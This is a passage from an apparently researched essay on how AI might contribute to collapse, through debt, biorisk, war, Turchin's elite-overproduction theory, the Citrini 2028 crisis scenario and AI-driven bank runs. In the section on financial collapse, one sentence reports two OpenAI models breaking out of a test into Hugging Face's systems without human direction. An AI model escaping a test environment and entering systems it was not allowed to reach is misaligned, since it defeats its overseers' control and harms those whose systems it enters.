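Some people claim that AI could solve particular crises. Elon Musk, for example, has said that only AI and robotics can solve the American debt problem. The estimated benefits of today's AI are much smaller than those people hope for from superintelligence. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that generative AI would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. Official projections put total deficits over that decade at more than $20 trillion, so AI would reduce them by less than 2 per cent.

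Advanced AI could make American public debt easier to sustain. The debt is about equal to a year's GDP, and the government runs a deficit of nearly 3 per cent of GDP before interest. The debt would therefore stop rising relative to GDP if economic growth exceeded the interest rate on the debt by nearly three percentage points. An AI boom could produce growth that fast, but heavy borrowing to build data centres could push up interest rates. Governments also raise much of their revenue from wages, so they would need new taxes if income moved from workers to the owners of machines.

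On climate change, *Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) estimates that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 per cent in 2035. That is several times what the agency expects data centres to emit, but far less than is needed to stop warming. The agency did not yet see companies and governments adopting the applications that widely. Better AI might invent cheaper batteries or reactors, but people would still have to build them and retire the old power plants.

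AI might help most against pandemics, by detecting outbreaks and designing vaccines quickly. But Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates soon, because many medical innovations need long clinical trials and then more time to reach large numbers of people. Such systems could also help people make pathogens. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. They expected safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA to bring it back down to 0.4 per cent. Most such epidemics would not come close to causing a collapse, but the survey suggests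 that ordinary controls could offset most of the added danger without superintelligence.

### AI as a source of the same dangers

The delay calculation holds r constant until superintelligence arrives, but AI could raise r before then. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. They also expect AI systems skilled in hacking and virology to make it easier for small groups to cause a catastrophe.

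Bostrom accepts much of this. He thinks systems just short of AGI could spread bioweapons, control swarms of drones, destabilise politics or help trigger a major war, and he sees this as a reason to keep any pause at that stage short. The table partly supports him. Raising r from 0.1 to 1 per cent shortens the best wait from 29 years to 8, but it also lowers the chance of getting through from 96 per cent to 84. A society already in this dangerous period should try to leave it quickly, but one that hasn't reached it may do better to enter it later and better prepared.

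Rivalry makes it harder to choose the best moment to launch. Binder observes that a government worried about its own survival will accept more AI risk than is good for humanity. In the example above, a government that saw a 1 per cent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once AI risk fell to 9 per cent. If the yearly risk to humanity were 0.1 per cent, it would be better for humanity to wait until AI risk fell to 1 per cent. Safety research could even backfire, because a technique that cut AI risk from 12 to 8 per cent might persuade the government to launch immediately, when otherwise it would have waited and the risk might have fallen further.

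International restraint could prevent this, but there is little of it so far. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. Badly designed restraint can also be dangerous. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work into military programmes, and that a ban without worldwide enforcement could leave it to the least cooperative states. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that very fast AI progress would force decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them.

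Alignment would not settle these conflicts, because two hostile governments could each have a superintelligence that served them faithfully and still go to war. To remove the threat of war, the systems would have to help rivals reach agreements that both sides trusted, or make one side too powerful for the other to fight. A government that expected its rival to become that powerful might attack before that happened.

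## The view that AI will create a frustrated elite and political breakdown

AI could also turn people against their government, even if every system worked as its makers intended. Peter Turchin's forecast of revolts by displaced graduates relies on structural-demographic theory, which Jack Goldstone developed in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991) to explain upheavals such as the English Civil War.

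Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds over decades, and then some event releases it. The Arab Spring began when a Tunisian fruit seller set himself on fire, which nobody could have predicted. Researchers using the theory try to measure the pressure and treat the triggers as unpredictable.

### How the pressure builds

*Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (Turchin, 2013) applied the theory to the United States. In his account, the process starts when workers outnumber jobs, or when unions and minimum-wage laws lose force, so that wages grow more slowly than the economy. The rest of the growth goes to the elite, and more people join it or try to. The number of top positions grows more slowly, so society ends up with more elites and would-be elites than positions for them, which he calls elite overproduction. Some of those who miss out become "counter-elites",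 who turn against the established order and lead discontented workers. Meanwhile, the state borrows more and loses the public's trust.

The political stress index, Ψ, multiplies three measures together:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

Mass mobilisation potential (MMP) stands for popular distress, elite mobilisation potential (EMP) for competition within the elite, and state fiscal distress (SFD) for the weakness of the government. Each is itself a product:

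MMP = (1/w) × (urban share of population) × (share aged 20–29)

EMP = (1/ε) × E/(s × N)

SFD = (public debt/GDP) × (share of people who distrust the government)

Here w is a typical worker's wage and ε is the average elite income, each divided by GDP per person. E is the number of elites, N is the population, and s is the number of government employees per inhabitant, which represents the supply of official posts.

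Because the index multiplies the three measures, a 30 per cent rise in each would more than double it (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 is about 2.2), while an average of the three would rise by only 30 per cent. If each measure rose by 50 per cent, the index would reach about 3.4 times its starting value. Even a 10 per cent rise in each of the seven terms inside the three formulas would nearly double it.

Multiplying the index's components is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since an angry population is more dangerous when it has capable leaders and the government can't pay its soldiers. It also means that if an AI boom halved the ratio of debt to GDP, that would cancel the effect on the index of a doubling of competition within the elite. The index has no natural unit and no threshold, so it can show that pressure has doubled but not how likely a revolution is.

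The size of the elite affects elite mobilisation potential (EMP) twice, once directly and once because a larger elite shares its income among more people. If the elite grows by 20 per cent while wages and the number of posts stay the same, EMP rises by 44 per cent. In Turchin's model of the United States, the elite roughly tripled relative to the population after 1980. Wealth data fit this fairly well. Between 1983 and 2007, the share of households worth more than $1 million, in 1995 dollars, rose from 2.9 to 6.3 per cent, and the share worth more than $5 million from 0.29 to 1.26 per cent.

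### Horses and lawyers

Turchin's undated essay "When A.I. Comes for the Elites" seems to have appeared around Thanksgiving 2023, judging by the first readers' comments. It begins with horses, which engines replaced on farms and roads. Between 1900 and 1960, the number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million. This caused no political trouble because horses had no social power.

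American men without degrees have done worse than other groups. Their real wages have stagnated since the late 1970s, which Turchin attributes more to lost bargaining power than to technology. He thinks they came to support populists such as Donald Trump because they had votes but few leaders or organisations of their own. Graduates displaced by AI would be more dangerous because they have the skills and connections to organise. Turchin blames a surplus of educated young people for revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring.

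Turchin worries most about lawyers. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law, and a law degree is the surest route to political office for Americans who aren't very rich. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. Starting salaries for law graduates have also split into two groups. In 2020, about a quarter of reported salaries were near $190,000 and about half were near $60,000, with almost none in between. Many graduates in the lower group owe $160,000 or more for their training. In the comments, Turchin adds that the upper group has been getting richer and smaller.

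The essay cites an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work. Turchin expects a "huge destabilizing shock" lasting perhaps a decade, until people learn to work with the machines. That would put the worst of it before the mid-2030s. But automating 44 per cent of the work would not necessarily eliminate the same share of jobs. One reader of the essay expected AI to find new grounds for lawsuits in complex cases, which could create more work for lawyers.

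The forecast is based on an argument from history, not on the stress index. If AI moved income from young lawyers to the shareholders of technology companies, average elite income would stay the same and so would the index. The index would change only later, if the lawyers' anger reduced trust in the government or if wages fell more widely. To track AI's effects, the index would also need a measure of income inequality within the elite.

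Turchin told *Le Monde* in October 2026 that he opposed restricting access to universities, according to Peter Turchin's *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory*, a list of his writings and press coverage. Although training fewer graduates would be the obvious remedy, he would rather shut down what he calls the wealth pump, the arrangements that move income from workers to the elite.

He has said little else about AI and elites recently. He discussed the essay and the outlook for law jobs with Hagens in *The 'Decline' of Nations*, a podcast from early 2025. In *Human Unpredictability is Overrated* (2026), he treats AI as a research tool, citing a model that predicts how people behave in experiments. He hardly needs AI to explain current politics, because he thinks the crisis has already begun. He credits Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor of New York in November 2025 largely to graduates who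 earn barely enough to live on.

### Would displaced graduates keep their power?

The comparison with horses assumes that graduates would still have social power after losing their jobs. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that people in general would. They argue that governments and companies have served human interests because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to anyone. A reader of Turchin's essay argued more bluntly that elites matter because people with guns obey them, and that a ruler with armed robots could do without both the elites and the people with guns.

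The two arguments probably apply at different times. For the next several years, armies, police forces and power stations will still need people, who can refuse to work or change sides. Graduates who lost their careers in that period could organise much as earlier counter-elites did. If machines later replaced soldiers, police and power station workers too, an uprising would be much less likely to succeed. The danger would then shift from political breakdown to a stable government that no longer needed its citizens.

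Displaced lawyers would also need allies, because in Turchin's theory popular anger and ambitious leaders have to combine to cause a breakdown. Small Wars Journal (2025), which applies the theory to AI, warns that workers who have long been harmed by new technology may enjoy seeing the well-educated harmed too. Resentment between the two groups would make an alliance harder.

### The forecast for 2020

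In 2010 Turchin forecast that instability would probably grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) checked this against an international database of riots and anti-government demonstrations. Both became about ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and rose sharply in Britain, France, Italy and Spain. The data ended in 2018, before the pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years before the forecast, depending on the country, so a forecast that extended the trend would have been wrong.

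This is a success, but it supports the theory less than it might seem to. Unrest rose from a very low level, and most of it was peaceful. After 2010, American demonstrations outnumbered riots five to one, whereas riots were more common in the late 1960s. Unrest also rose in all five countries at about the same time, which suggests a shared cause such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of social media.

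Part of the mechanism Turchin expected also failed to appear. In 2013 he thought demand for labour would stagnate until about 2020 and real wages would keep falling unless politicians intervened. Instead, American unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent in 2019, and real wages rose in the second half of the decade.

### Does America have a surplus elite?

The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, accuses Turchin of switching between two meanings of "elite". If the elite means people with degrees and good incomes, most of those who wanted to join it have succeeded. Median household income was $80,610 for all Americans, $117,600 for college graduates and $172,100 for people with professional degrees. About 5 per cent of recent graduates were unemployed, and graduates were no more likely than thirty years earlier to be in jobs that didn't need a degree.

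If "elite" means people in scarce positions, such as senators or professors, there have always been more candidates than positions. The job market for new history PhDs was about as bad in the 1970s as it is now. Mounk also thinks the theory is wrong about who rebels, since Trump's movement depends on working-class voters and on figures such as Steve Bannon, who have little in common with an unemployed historian.

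Turchin can answer some of this criticism with his data. A median doesn't show a split like the one in lawyers' starting salaries, although many of the lower-paid lawyers will earn more later. His would-be elites also include rich outsiders. The number of congressional candidates who spent at least half a million dollars of their own money rose from 30 in 2004 to 58 in 2010. But counting both millionaires and indebted graduates makes the category very broad, as both Mounk and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama have complained.

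The measures of elite overproduction are also indirect. In *Age of Discord II*, Turchin uses the size of the largest fortunes, the cost of elite education and polarisation in Congress, none of which counts the people who tried to enter the elite and failed.

Mounk's criticism weakens the argument about AI less than it first appears to, because he agrees that unemployed graduates can destabilise a country. He cites South Korea, where law schools in 1960 produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb, and student protests brought down the president that year. He denies only that America is in a similar position today. If AI put graduates out of work on that scale, his reasoning would imply unrest. The data on graduate hiring since 2022 don't yet show whether AI has begun to do this.

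### Can the theory be wrong?

Mounk also calls the theory unfalsifiable. It says America was unstable from the 1850s to the 1910s and has been again since the 1970s. These periods cover about two-thirds of the time since 1850, so almost any upheaval has a good chance of falling inside them.

Some of Turchin's explanations for evidence that doesn't fit his theory add to the suspicion. He thought rising social pressure might show up in the murder rate, which instead fell in the 1990s. He suggests that a fourfold rise in imprisonment held it down, and says that murder isn't one of the theory's main variables. He also finds a separate fifty-year cycle of American violence, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. There was no peak in 1820, which he thinks was because social conditions were good. Either explanation may be right, but a theory that allows enough explanations like these could fit almost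 any history.

The blogger Scott Alexander wondered whether Turchin had picked the data series that fit the theory. In *Why Theory Is Important*, Turchin replies that the theory determined which variables he used, and that he had published its general predictions before testing them on the United States. Turchin and Korotayev concede that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because he tested the theory on some of the cases he had used to build it. They say that most later studies avoided this by using new data, and that researchers have now examined at least twenty crises in detail.

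A list of crises can't show how often pressure rises without causing one. Hoyer et al. (2025) begin to fill this gap by studying societies that reformed in time to avoid a crisis, including England and Russia in the mid-nineteenth century. In September 2025, Georg Orlandi and Turchin published a forecast for Japan up to 2050, which should provide a cleaner test because they plan to check it after ten years.

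The age of the population is a simpler test of whether Turchin keeps to his own formula. People in their twenties are the most likely to join a revolt, and in 2013 he cited projections that their number in the United States would peak in 2017–18. When a reader of the AI essay raised this, Turchin agreed that the number was falling but said that other causes mattered more. His formula supports this. If the share of people in their twenties fell by a tenth, the index would too, but an 11 per cent rise in any other term would cancel the fall. In a country with South Korea's birth rate, the share could eventually halve, which would be much harder to offset, though pension debts would raise the index.

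The same reader pointed out that Goldstone now thinks he understated ideology's role in causing revolutions. People take the risk of rebelling when they believe that their rulers are evil and that change can succeed. The index includes distrust of government but has no term for belief in an alternative.

### Revolution or collapse?

Turchin writes that societies with large numbers of frustrated graduates have usually ended in revolution, civil war or both. A society can go through either without collapsing. France went through three revolutions, two empires and two catastrophic military defeats between 1789 and 1870, but had a working central state for nearly all of that time. The American Civil War killed more than 600,000 people and left the federal government stronger. In nearly all the crises that Turchin and Korotayev list, the state recovered or new rulers took it over.

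The theory therefore predicts a struggle for control of the state, with collapse as one possible outcome. Turchin (2025), in *How Do Societies End “End Times”?*, compares a society approaching a crisis to a huge ball rolling down a narrow valley. The ball is very hard to stop, but at the point of crisis the valley opens out, and small groups can influence which of many directions the society takes, from peaceful reform to "utter collapse". Most societies then spend decades in disunity, though the periods of intense violence are shorter, with a median of 10 to 15 years.

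Turchin points to the New Deal as proof that America can reform without a revolution. A critic quoted in Leiter Reports' *Peter Turchin's False Prophecy* (2023) replies that the Second World War and postwar rebuilding did more than the New Deal to sustain the equality of the following decades. If so, reform alone may not be enough to shut down the wealth pump.

A revolution in Turchin's sense may not involve much violence. Peter Turchin's *Work on Political Instability* records that he told an interviewer in November 2025 that the United States was in the middle of one. A month earlier, he had written that Trump's movement had seized power, which it did by winning an election. If that counts as a revolution, AI could help cause one without bringing the country close to collapse.

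A long civil war in the United States could do far more damage now than in the 1860s, because modern cities need electricity and food deliveries every day and the country has thousands of nuclear weapons. The stress index doesn't measure these dangers. When a reader complained that the AI essay left out climate change, Turchin agreed that "lots of things are missing" and mentioned the growing risk of nuclear war.

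## The view that AI could cause a financial crisis

The professionals in Turchin's forecast threaten the state because they know how to organise. They also spend and owe a lot of money, so if AI took their jobs, businesses would lose their best customers and banks would lose some of their safest borrowers. In this scenario, the crisis comes from AI working as well as its investors hope, whereas the more familiar fear is that it will disappoint them. Another fear is that the AI financial institutions use could lead many of them to sell or stop lending at the same time.

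### The Citrini scenario

The best-known account of the first danger is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published by the investment research firm Citrini Research on 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo dated 30 June 2028, when unemployment in the United States has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, a leading index of American shares, is 38 per cent below its October 2026 peak. Citrini calls this "a scenario, not a prediction".

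The trouble starts when AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, let companies write software they used to rent, so software suppliers have to cut their prices. Suppliers that charge per user also lose revenue when their customers lay off staff, because a customer with 15 per cent fewer employees needs 15 per cent fewer licences. The suppliers respond by cutting their own staff and buying more AI, and other companies with many office workers do the same. Meanwhile, shopping agents that compare every price wipe out much of the profit of travel sites, insurers, estate agents and card companies.

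Falling sales don't stop this, because AI is replacing a larger expense. One company in the scenario cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, so its total costs fall by $15 million.

The displaced workers take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year now drives for Uber for $45,000, and people like her push down the pay of existing drivers. The top 10 per cent of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, so Citrini estimates that losing 2 per cent of white-collar jobs would cut discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent. Savings hide the damage for a few months, but by the second quarter of 2027 the economy is in recession.

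The losses then spread to private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than banks. These funds had lent more than $2.5 trillion by 2026, much of it to software companies whose subscription income seemed safe. In September 2027 the customer-service software company Zendesk defaults on a $5 billion loan. The funds should be able to wait for a recovery, since their investors can't withdraw early. But much of their money comes from life insurers, and regulators now make the insurers hold more capital against such loans. The insurers must raise money or sell assets in a falling market, and in November 2027 the stock market crashes.

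Mortgages are a much larger danger than private credit. If a tenth of all private credit had gone to software companies and lenders lost half of it, the loss would be about $125 billion, or 1 per cent of the $13 trillion American mortgage market. The borrowers in the scenario have excellent credit records and made 20 per cent down payments, unlike many in 2008, who could never have afforded their loans. Their loans go bad only because their incomes fall later. By June 2028 house prices in San Francisco have dropped 11 per cent in a year, though missed payments are still well below 2008 levels. If the mortgage market fails, Citrini expects the fall in share prices to be close to the 57 per cent fall in the 2008 crisis.

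Lower pay also reduces tax revenue. Labour's share of GDP has fallen from 56 per cent in 2024 to 46 per cent, and federal revenue is 12 per cent below official projections while more people need help. Politicians discuss payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computing, but cannot agree.

On the first day of trading after the essay appeared, the Dow Jones index lost 800 points and IBM fell 13 per cent, its worst day since 2000, according to Small (2026) in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*. American Express and the private credit firms KKR and Blackstone, all of which Citrini had named, also fell. A market strategist quoted by DigitalToday was surprised that "literally a piece of fiction" could cause such turmoil.

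The essay was probably only one of several causes. Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) links IBM's fall to new features in Anthropic's Claude Code and also mentions uncertainty about tariffs. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) reports that software shares had fallen repeatedly since 30 January, when Anthropic released tools for sales and marketing work. Investors were clearly nervous about AI, but their nervousness is not evidence that Citrini's chain of events would happen.

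### Why firms might automate too much

If mass layoffs would ruin business for everyone, one might expect sensible firms to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why they might not. In their model, N identical firms sell to the same customers. Replacing a worker saves a firm

s = w − c,

where w is the wage and c is the cost of AI to do the same work. The worker recovers a share η of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and workers spend a share λ of their income on these firms' products. Each replacement therefore costs the firms, taken together, sales of

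ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w.

The firm that replaces the worker loses only ℓ/N, and its rivals lose the rest of ℓ. That firm gains by automating if s is greater than ℓ/N, but the firms as a group gain only if s is greater than ℓ.

Suppose ten firms can each get a day's work done for $100 by a person or $60 by AI. Workers spend 80 per cent of their income on the firms' products, and displaced workers recover a quarter of their pay. Replacing a worker saves a firm $40 a day and cuts the ten firms' total sales by $60, but the firm's own share of that loss is only $6. Each firm is therefore $34 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. If all ten automate, each loses $20 a day for every job it replaces. An agreement not to automate would not last, because every firm would gain by breaking it. A monopolist would bear the full $60 loss and so would keep the worker, which means the problem is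 worst in industries with many competitors.

Firms fall into this trap only when AI is fairly expensive. If AI cost $10 a day, replacing a worker would save $90 and destroy $60 of sales, so the firms would make more money if they all automated. In Citrini's scenario, an AI agent does the $180,000 manager's work for $200 a month. If every job were that easy to automate, the model would predict higher profits, whereas squeezed profits drive Citrini's spiral. Firms could still automate too much if each additional task were harder to automate. In one of the paper's examples, where AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, they automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits.

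The model also covers a single period in which lost demand lowers prices but not output, so it contains no second round of layoffs. Chen (2026) tries to add later rounds in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*. In that model, labour's share of income can hold steady, settle at a lower level or fall towards zero, depending on how fast AI takes over old tasks and how fast new ones appear. But the draft's stability equation implies that faster automation makes a runaway spiral less likely, the opposite of what its text concludes, so it doesn't establish that layoffs could keep causing more layoffs without limit. Chen has since replaced the draft with a different paper.

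### What could replace the lost wages

Whether total spending falls depends on who gets the money that companies save. Suppose a company replaces a worker paid $100 with AI that costs $20, saving $80. The worker finds another job at $40. If workers spend 90 per cent of their income, this worker's spending falls by $54. The AI's supplier spends its $20 on electricity, equipment and staff, leaving a gap of $34. Total spending therefore falls unless the people who receive the company's $80 spend at least $34 of it.

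That saving can go to the owners as profit or to customers as lower prices. In the table, customers spend 90 per cent of what lower prices save them, and owners spend or invest 30 per cent of their extra profit unless stated otherwise. The table values all purchases at the old prices.

| Where the $80 goes | New spending from the $80 | Change in total spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All to profit | $24 | −$10 |
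| All to profit, but owners spend or invest only 10% | $8 | −$26 |
| Half to profit, half to lower prices | $48 | +$14 |
| $60 to profit, $20 in tax for displaced workers | $36 | +$2 |

Without price cuts or transfers, owners would have to spend or invest 42.5 per cent of the extra profit to keep total spending from falling. A boom in data centre construction could raise their spending to that share, but with weak competition and cautious owners, total spending would fall.

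Transfers such as a universal basic income can fill the gap, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that neither a basic income nor a tax on profits changes any firm's decision to automate. Retraining and profit-sharing reduce excess automation, but in their model only a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that rivals lose, eliminates it. In the ten-firm example, that tax would be $54 a day, enough to make every firm keep its workers. They also note that layoffs have not yet reached the scale their argument requires. If layoffs did reach that scale, the sign would be falling profits in the industries that were cutting staff.

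Even if total spending holds up, the displaced worker is $60 poorer. Lower prices reduce the worker's grocery bill but not a mortgage payment fixed in dollars, and most of the gains go to other people. Mortgage defaults could therefore rise even while the economy grows. This part of Citrini's scenario does not depend on a general fall in demand.

The table also leaves out the central bank, which could determine the outcome. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) considers an economy in which workers spend everything they earn, owners save much of their income, and wages adjust slowly. In its example, AI raises the owners' share of income from 40 to 43 per cent. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate unchanged, owners consume and invest the same amount as before, which was 40 out of an initial output of 100. Output then has to fall to about 93, where 40 is 43 per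 cent of it.

With full employment, the same technology would eventually raise output by 10 per cent and leave workers consuming more than before. To achieve full employment, the central bank would have to accept some inflation at first and set much lower interest rates later. If rates reached zero, it could do little more, so Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour. They don't claim that a slump is likely.

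In the model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026), consumption can fall even though wages and prices adjust freely. This happens if a few people own the AI profits and displaced workers have trouble regaining skilled jobs. Consumption rises if ownership is wider and productivity gains are larger. A rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between the two cases. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 40 per cent if AI creates no new tasks for people, and at about 60 per cent if new tasks balance the automated ones.

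### Citadel Securities' rebuttal

The trading firm Citadel Securities answered Citrini within days. In its *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), Frank Flight first argued that there was no sign that AI was displacing workers on a large scale. Unemployment was 4.28 per cent, job postings for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year, and the share of Americans who used AI at work every day was stable.

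Flight expects AI adoption to stay gradual. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, and then level off, because companies have to reorganise, regulators step in and later uses are less profitable. Even AI that could improve itself would spread this way. Replacing office workers would also take far more computing power than companies now use. That demand would raise the price of computing, and people would keep their jobs wherever AI became more expensive than they are.

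That last limit is weak if AI is as cheap as in Citrini's scenario. The product manager costs $15,000 a month and the agent $200, so the agent would still cost less at 70 times its price. A shortage of chips could still slow the change for some years, giving displaced workers more time to find other jobs.

Flight's other arguments concern demand. Steam power, electricity and computers all let firms produce more at lower cost, and living standards rose. Owners tend to spend less of their income than workers do, but they can still spend their profits, reinvest them or pay them in tax. If measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. Democratic governments would probably respond to mass displacement with new taxes, spending or regulation. Much physical, personal and supervisory work would remain costly to automate, and AI might make office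 workers more useful, as Microsoft Office did. Flight also recalls that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would bring a fifteen-hour week, but people chose to consume more instead.

He concludes that a lasting slump would require five things together: much faster adoption, almost total replacement of labour, no government response, hardly any new investment, and unlimited growth in computing.

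The accounting argument rules out what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates, but it doesn't rule out a slump. Firms that cannot sell their goods will make fewer of them, so measured output will fall along with demand. A slump also doesn't require AI to replace almost all labour. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, a shift of three percentage points of income is enough to cause one if the central bank doesn't respond. The government's response therefore matters more than the other conditions on Flight's list.

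### Other replies and Citrini's defenders

Other critics also appeal to history. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, reports that the investment strategist Tom Lee compares AI to frozen food, which helped cut farming from 30–40 per cent of jobs to 2–5 per cent while other industries grew. Bloch (2026), in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, wrote an optimistic counterpart to Citrini's memo, with the same date but unemployment at 3.1 per cent. Bloch says the assumptions behind the pessimistic version have failed every test for two centuries.

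Citrini's essay had anticipated this objection. Earlier machines created jobs that only people could do, but AI keeps improving at the tasks that displaced workers would move to. Farm employment also shrank over generations, and many farmers' children chose other work. The office workers in Citrini's scenario have only about two years to adjust, and they have thirty-year mortgages to pay.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, counts the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who leaned towards Citadel's side. But Armstrong later discussed a historical parallel that could help Citrini's case, the "Engels' pause", a period around 1800 when British output per person rose but wages stagnated. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky had sent him the parallel. The economist Robert Allen, who named the pause,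 told Armstrong that Britain and the United States have been in another one since the early 1970s. Analysts at Bank of America likewise found that recent productivity gains had gone largely to profits.

The parallel supports Citrini on wages but not on demand. It suggests that workers can miss out on the gains from new machines for decades, much longer than most mortgage borrowers could wait. But British output kept growing while wages stagnated, so other people's spending, including investment, must have made up for what workers could not spend.

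### Selling at machine speed

A crisis could also begin inside the financial system, without job losses triggering it. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), Danielsson and Uthemann, economists from the London School of Economics and the Bank of Canada, use game theory to argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. They think it will worsen old weaknesses such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of ready cash.

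When markets fall, a bank has to decide whether to run, by selling assets and withdrawing credit, or to stay. Staying is more profitable if the trouble passes, but running first is safest if other banks are about to run. Danielsson (2026), in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, says that banks seek profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the other one. On that day, each bank's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

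Investors that use similar AI systems are more likely to sell at the same time. Suppose that ten funds own the same bonds, and that the price collapses if six or more sell together. On a bad day, each fund's system has a 20 per cent chance of recommending a sale. If the ten systems judge independently, the chance of six or more sales is about 0.6 per cent. If all ten funds use the same system and get the same recommendation, the chance is 20 per cent. Each fund is equally likely to sell in both cases, so a regulator who checked the funds one at a time would see no difference.

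Danielsson expects most institutions to rely on a few leading models and data suppliers. Supervisors may use the same models, miss the same dangers, and then mistake the agreement for evidence of safety. The systems could also influence one another without communicating, because each treats the others' sales as information. They may be least reliable in severe crises, because these are rare and provide little data to learn from.

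The treasury departments that manage banks' cash are already among the largest users of AI in banking. In Danielsson's timeline, AI systems react within seconds and credit dries up within minutes or hours, but official help takes days or weeks. In September 2008, officials had a weekend to look for a buyer for Lehman Brothers. A run driven by AI systems might be over before officials could meet, and a convincing fake report that a bank was failing could start one before anybody checked it.

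AI could also steady the market. If the systems predicted that a shock would pass, they would keep their assets or buy more, and if every bank used the same model, it could keep them all from panicking. The argument that AI would cause runs is based on theory and on earlier episodes of automated trading. Computerised selling contributed to the crash of October 1987, and in August 2007 funds with similar strategies all sold at the same time. The 1987 crash did not lead to an American recession, which suggests that fast selling does lasting damage only when there is also a deeper weakness. Heavy job losses among mortgage borrowers could be such a weakness. Banks would then have good reason to doubt one another's assets, and AI could turn those doubts into a run within hours.

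### From crisis to collapse

Even Citrini writes that "repricing is not the same as collapse". Unemployment of 10.2 per cent would be close to the American peak in 2009. Unemployment reached about 25 per cent in the Great Depression, but the federal government survived and took on new powers. A crisis caused by successful AI would leave factories, power stations and data centres intact and able to produce more than before. A working government could tax or borrow some of that output and pay it to people who had lost their jobs.

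For a financial crisis to cause a collapse, something would have to stop the central bank from getting money to banks. A failure of the payment system could do this. If a cyberattack disabled the system during a run, the central bank could create money but not deliver it to the banks that needed it. Danielsson argues that an attack which banks could absorb on a calm day might be disastrous in a crisis, and that a hostile state could wait for one. He cites an incident in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without a person directing them. A long payment failure would stop wages and then deliveries of food and fuel. To cause a collapse, it would have to last until emergency cash, credit and rationing had also failed, which is much less likely than an outage of a few days.

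Governments could also run out of money or fail to agree on how to use it. The United States can create the dollars it borrows, at the risk of inflation, but its states and other countries that borrow in dollars cannot. In Citrini's scenario, India loses much of its income from software services, the rupee falls 18 per cent in four months, and the government begins talks with the International Monetary Fund.

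Such a crisis would be most politically dangerous if it raised all three parts of Turchin's stress index at once, by lowering wages, putting more professionals out of work, and leaving the government deeper in debt and less trusted. In the scenario, by June 2028 protesters have blockaded the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks, and American politicians are still arguing about how to pay the people who lost their jobs.

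## The view that AI strengthens the inequality that brought down past states

If most of the gains from AI went to the people who own it, societies would become more unequal even if no financial crisis followed. Luke Kemp, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), thinks inequality has been bringing down states for five thousand years. In an interview carried by NZCity, he called it "the master variable behind crisis and collapse". In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he describes the state as a dominance hierarchy, in which one person or group rules through its ability to hurt others. He calls such states Goliaths because, like the biblical giant, they look strong but fall easily. Their rulers take more and more from everyone else, until the population is too poor and resentful to support them in a crisis.

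El Podcast's *From Rome to Right Now* quotes Kemp as calling AI "an accelerant" of arms races, surveillance and economic extraction.

### Three conditions for domination

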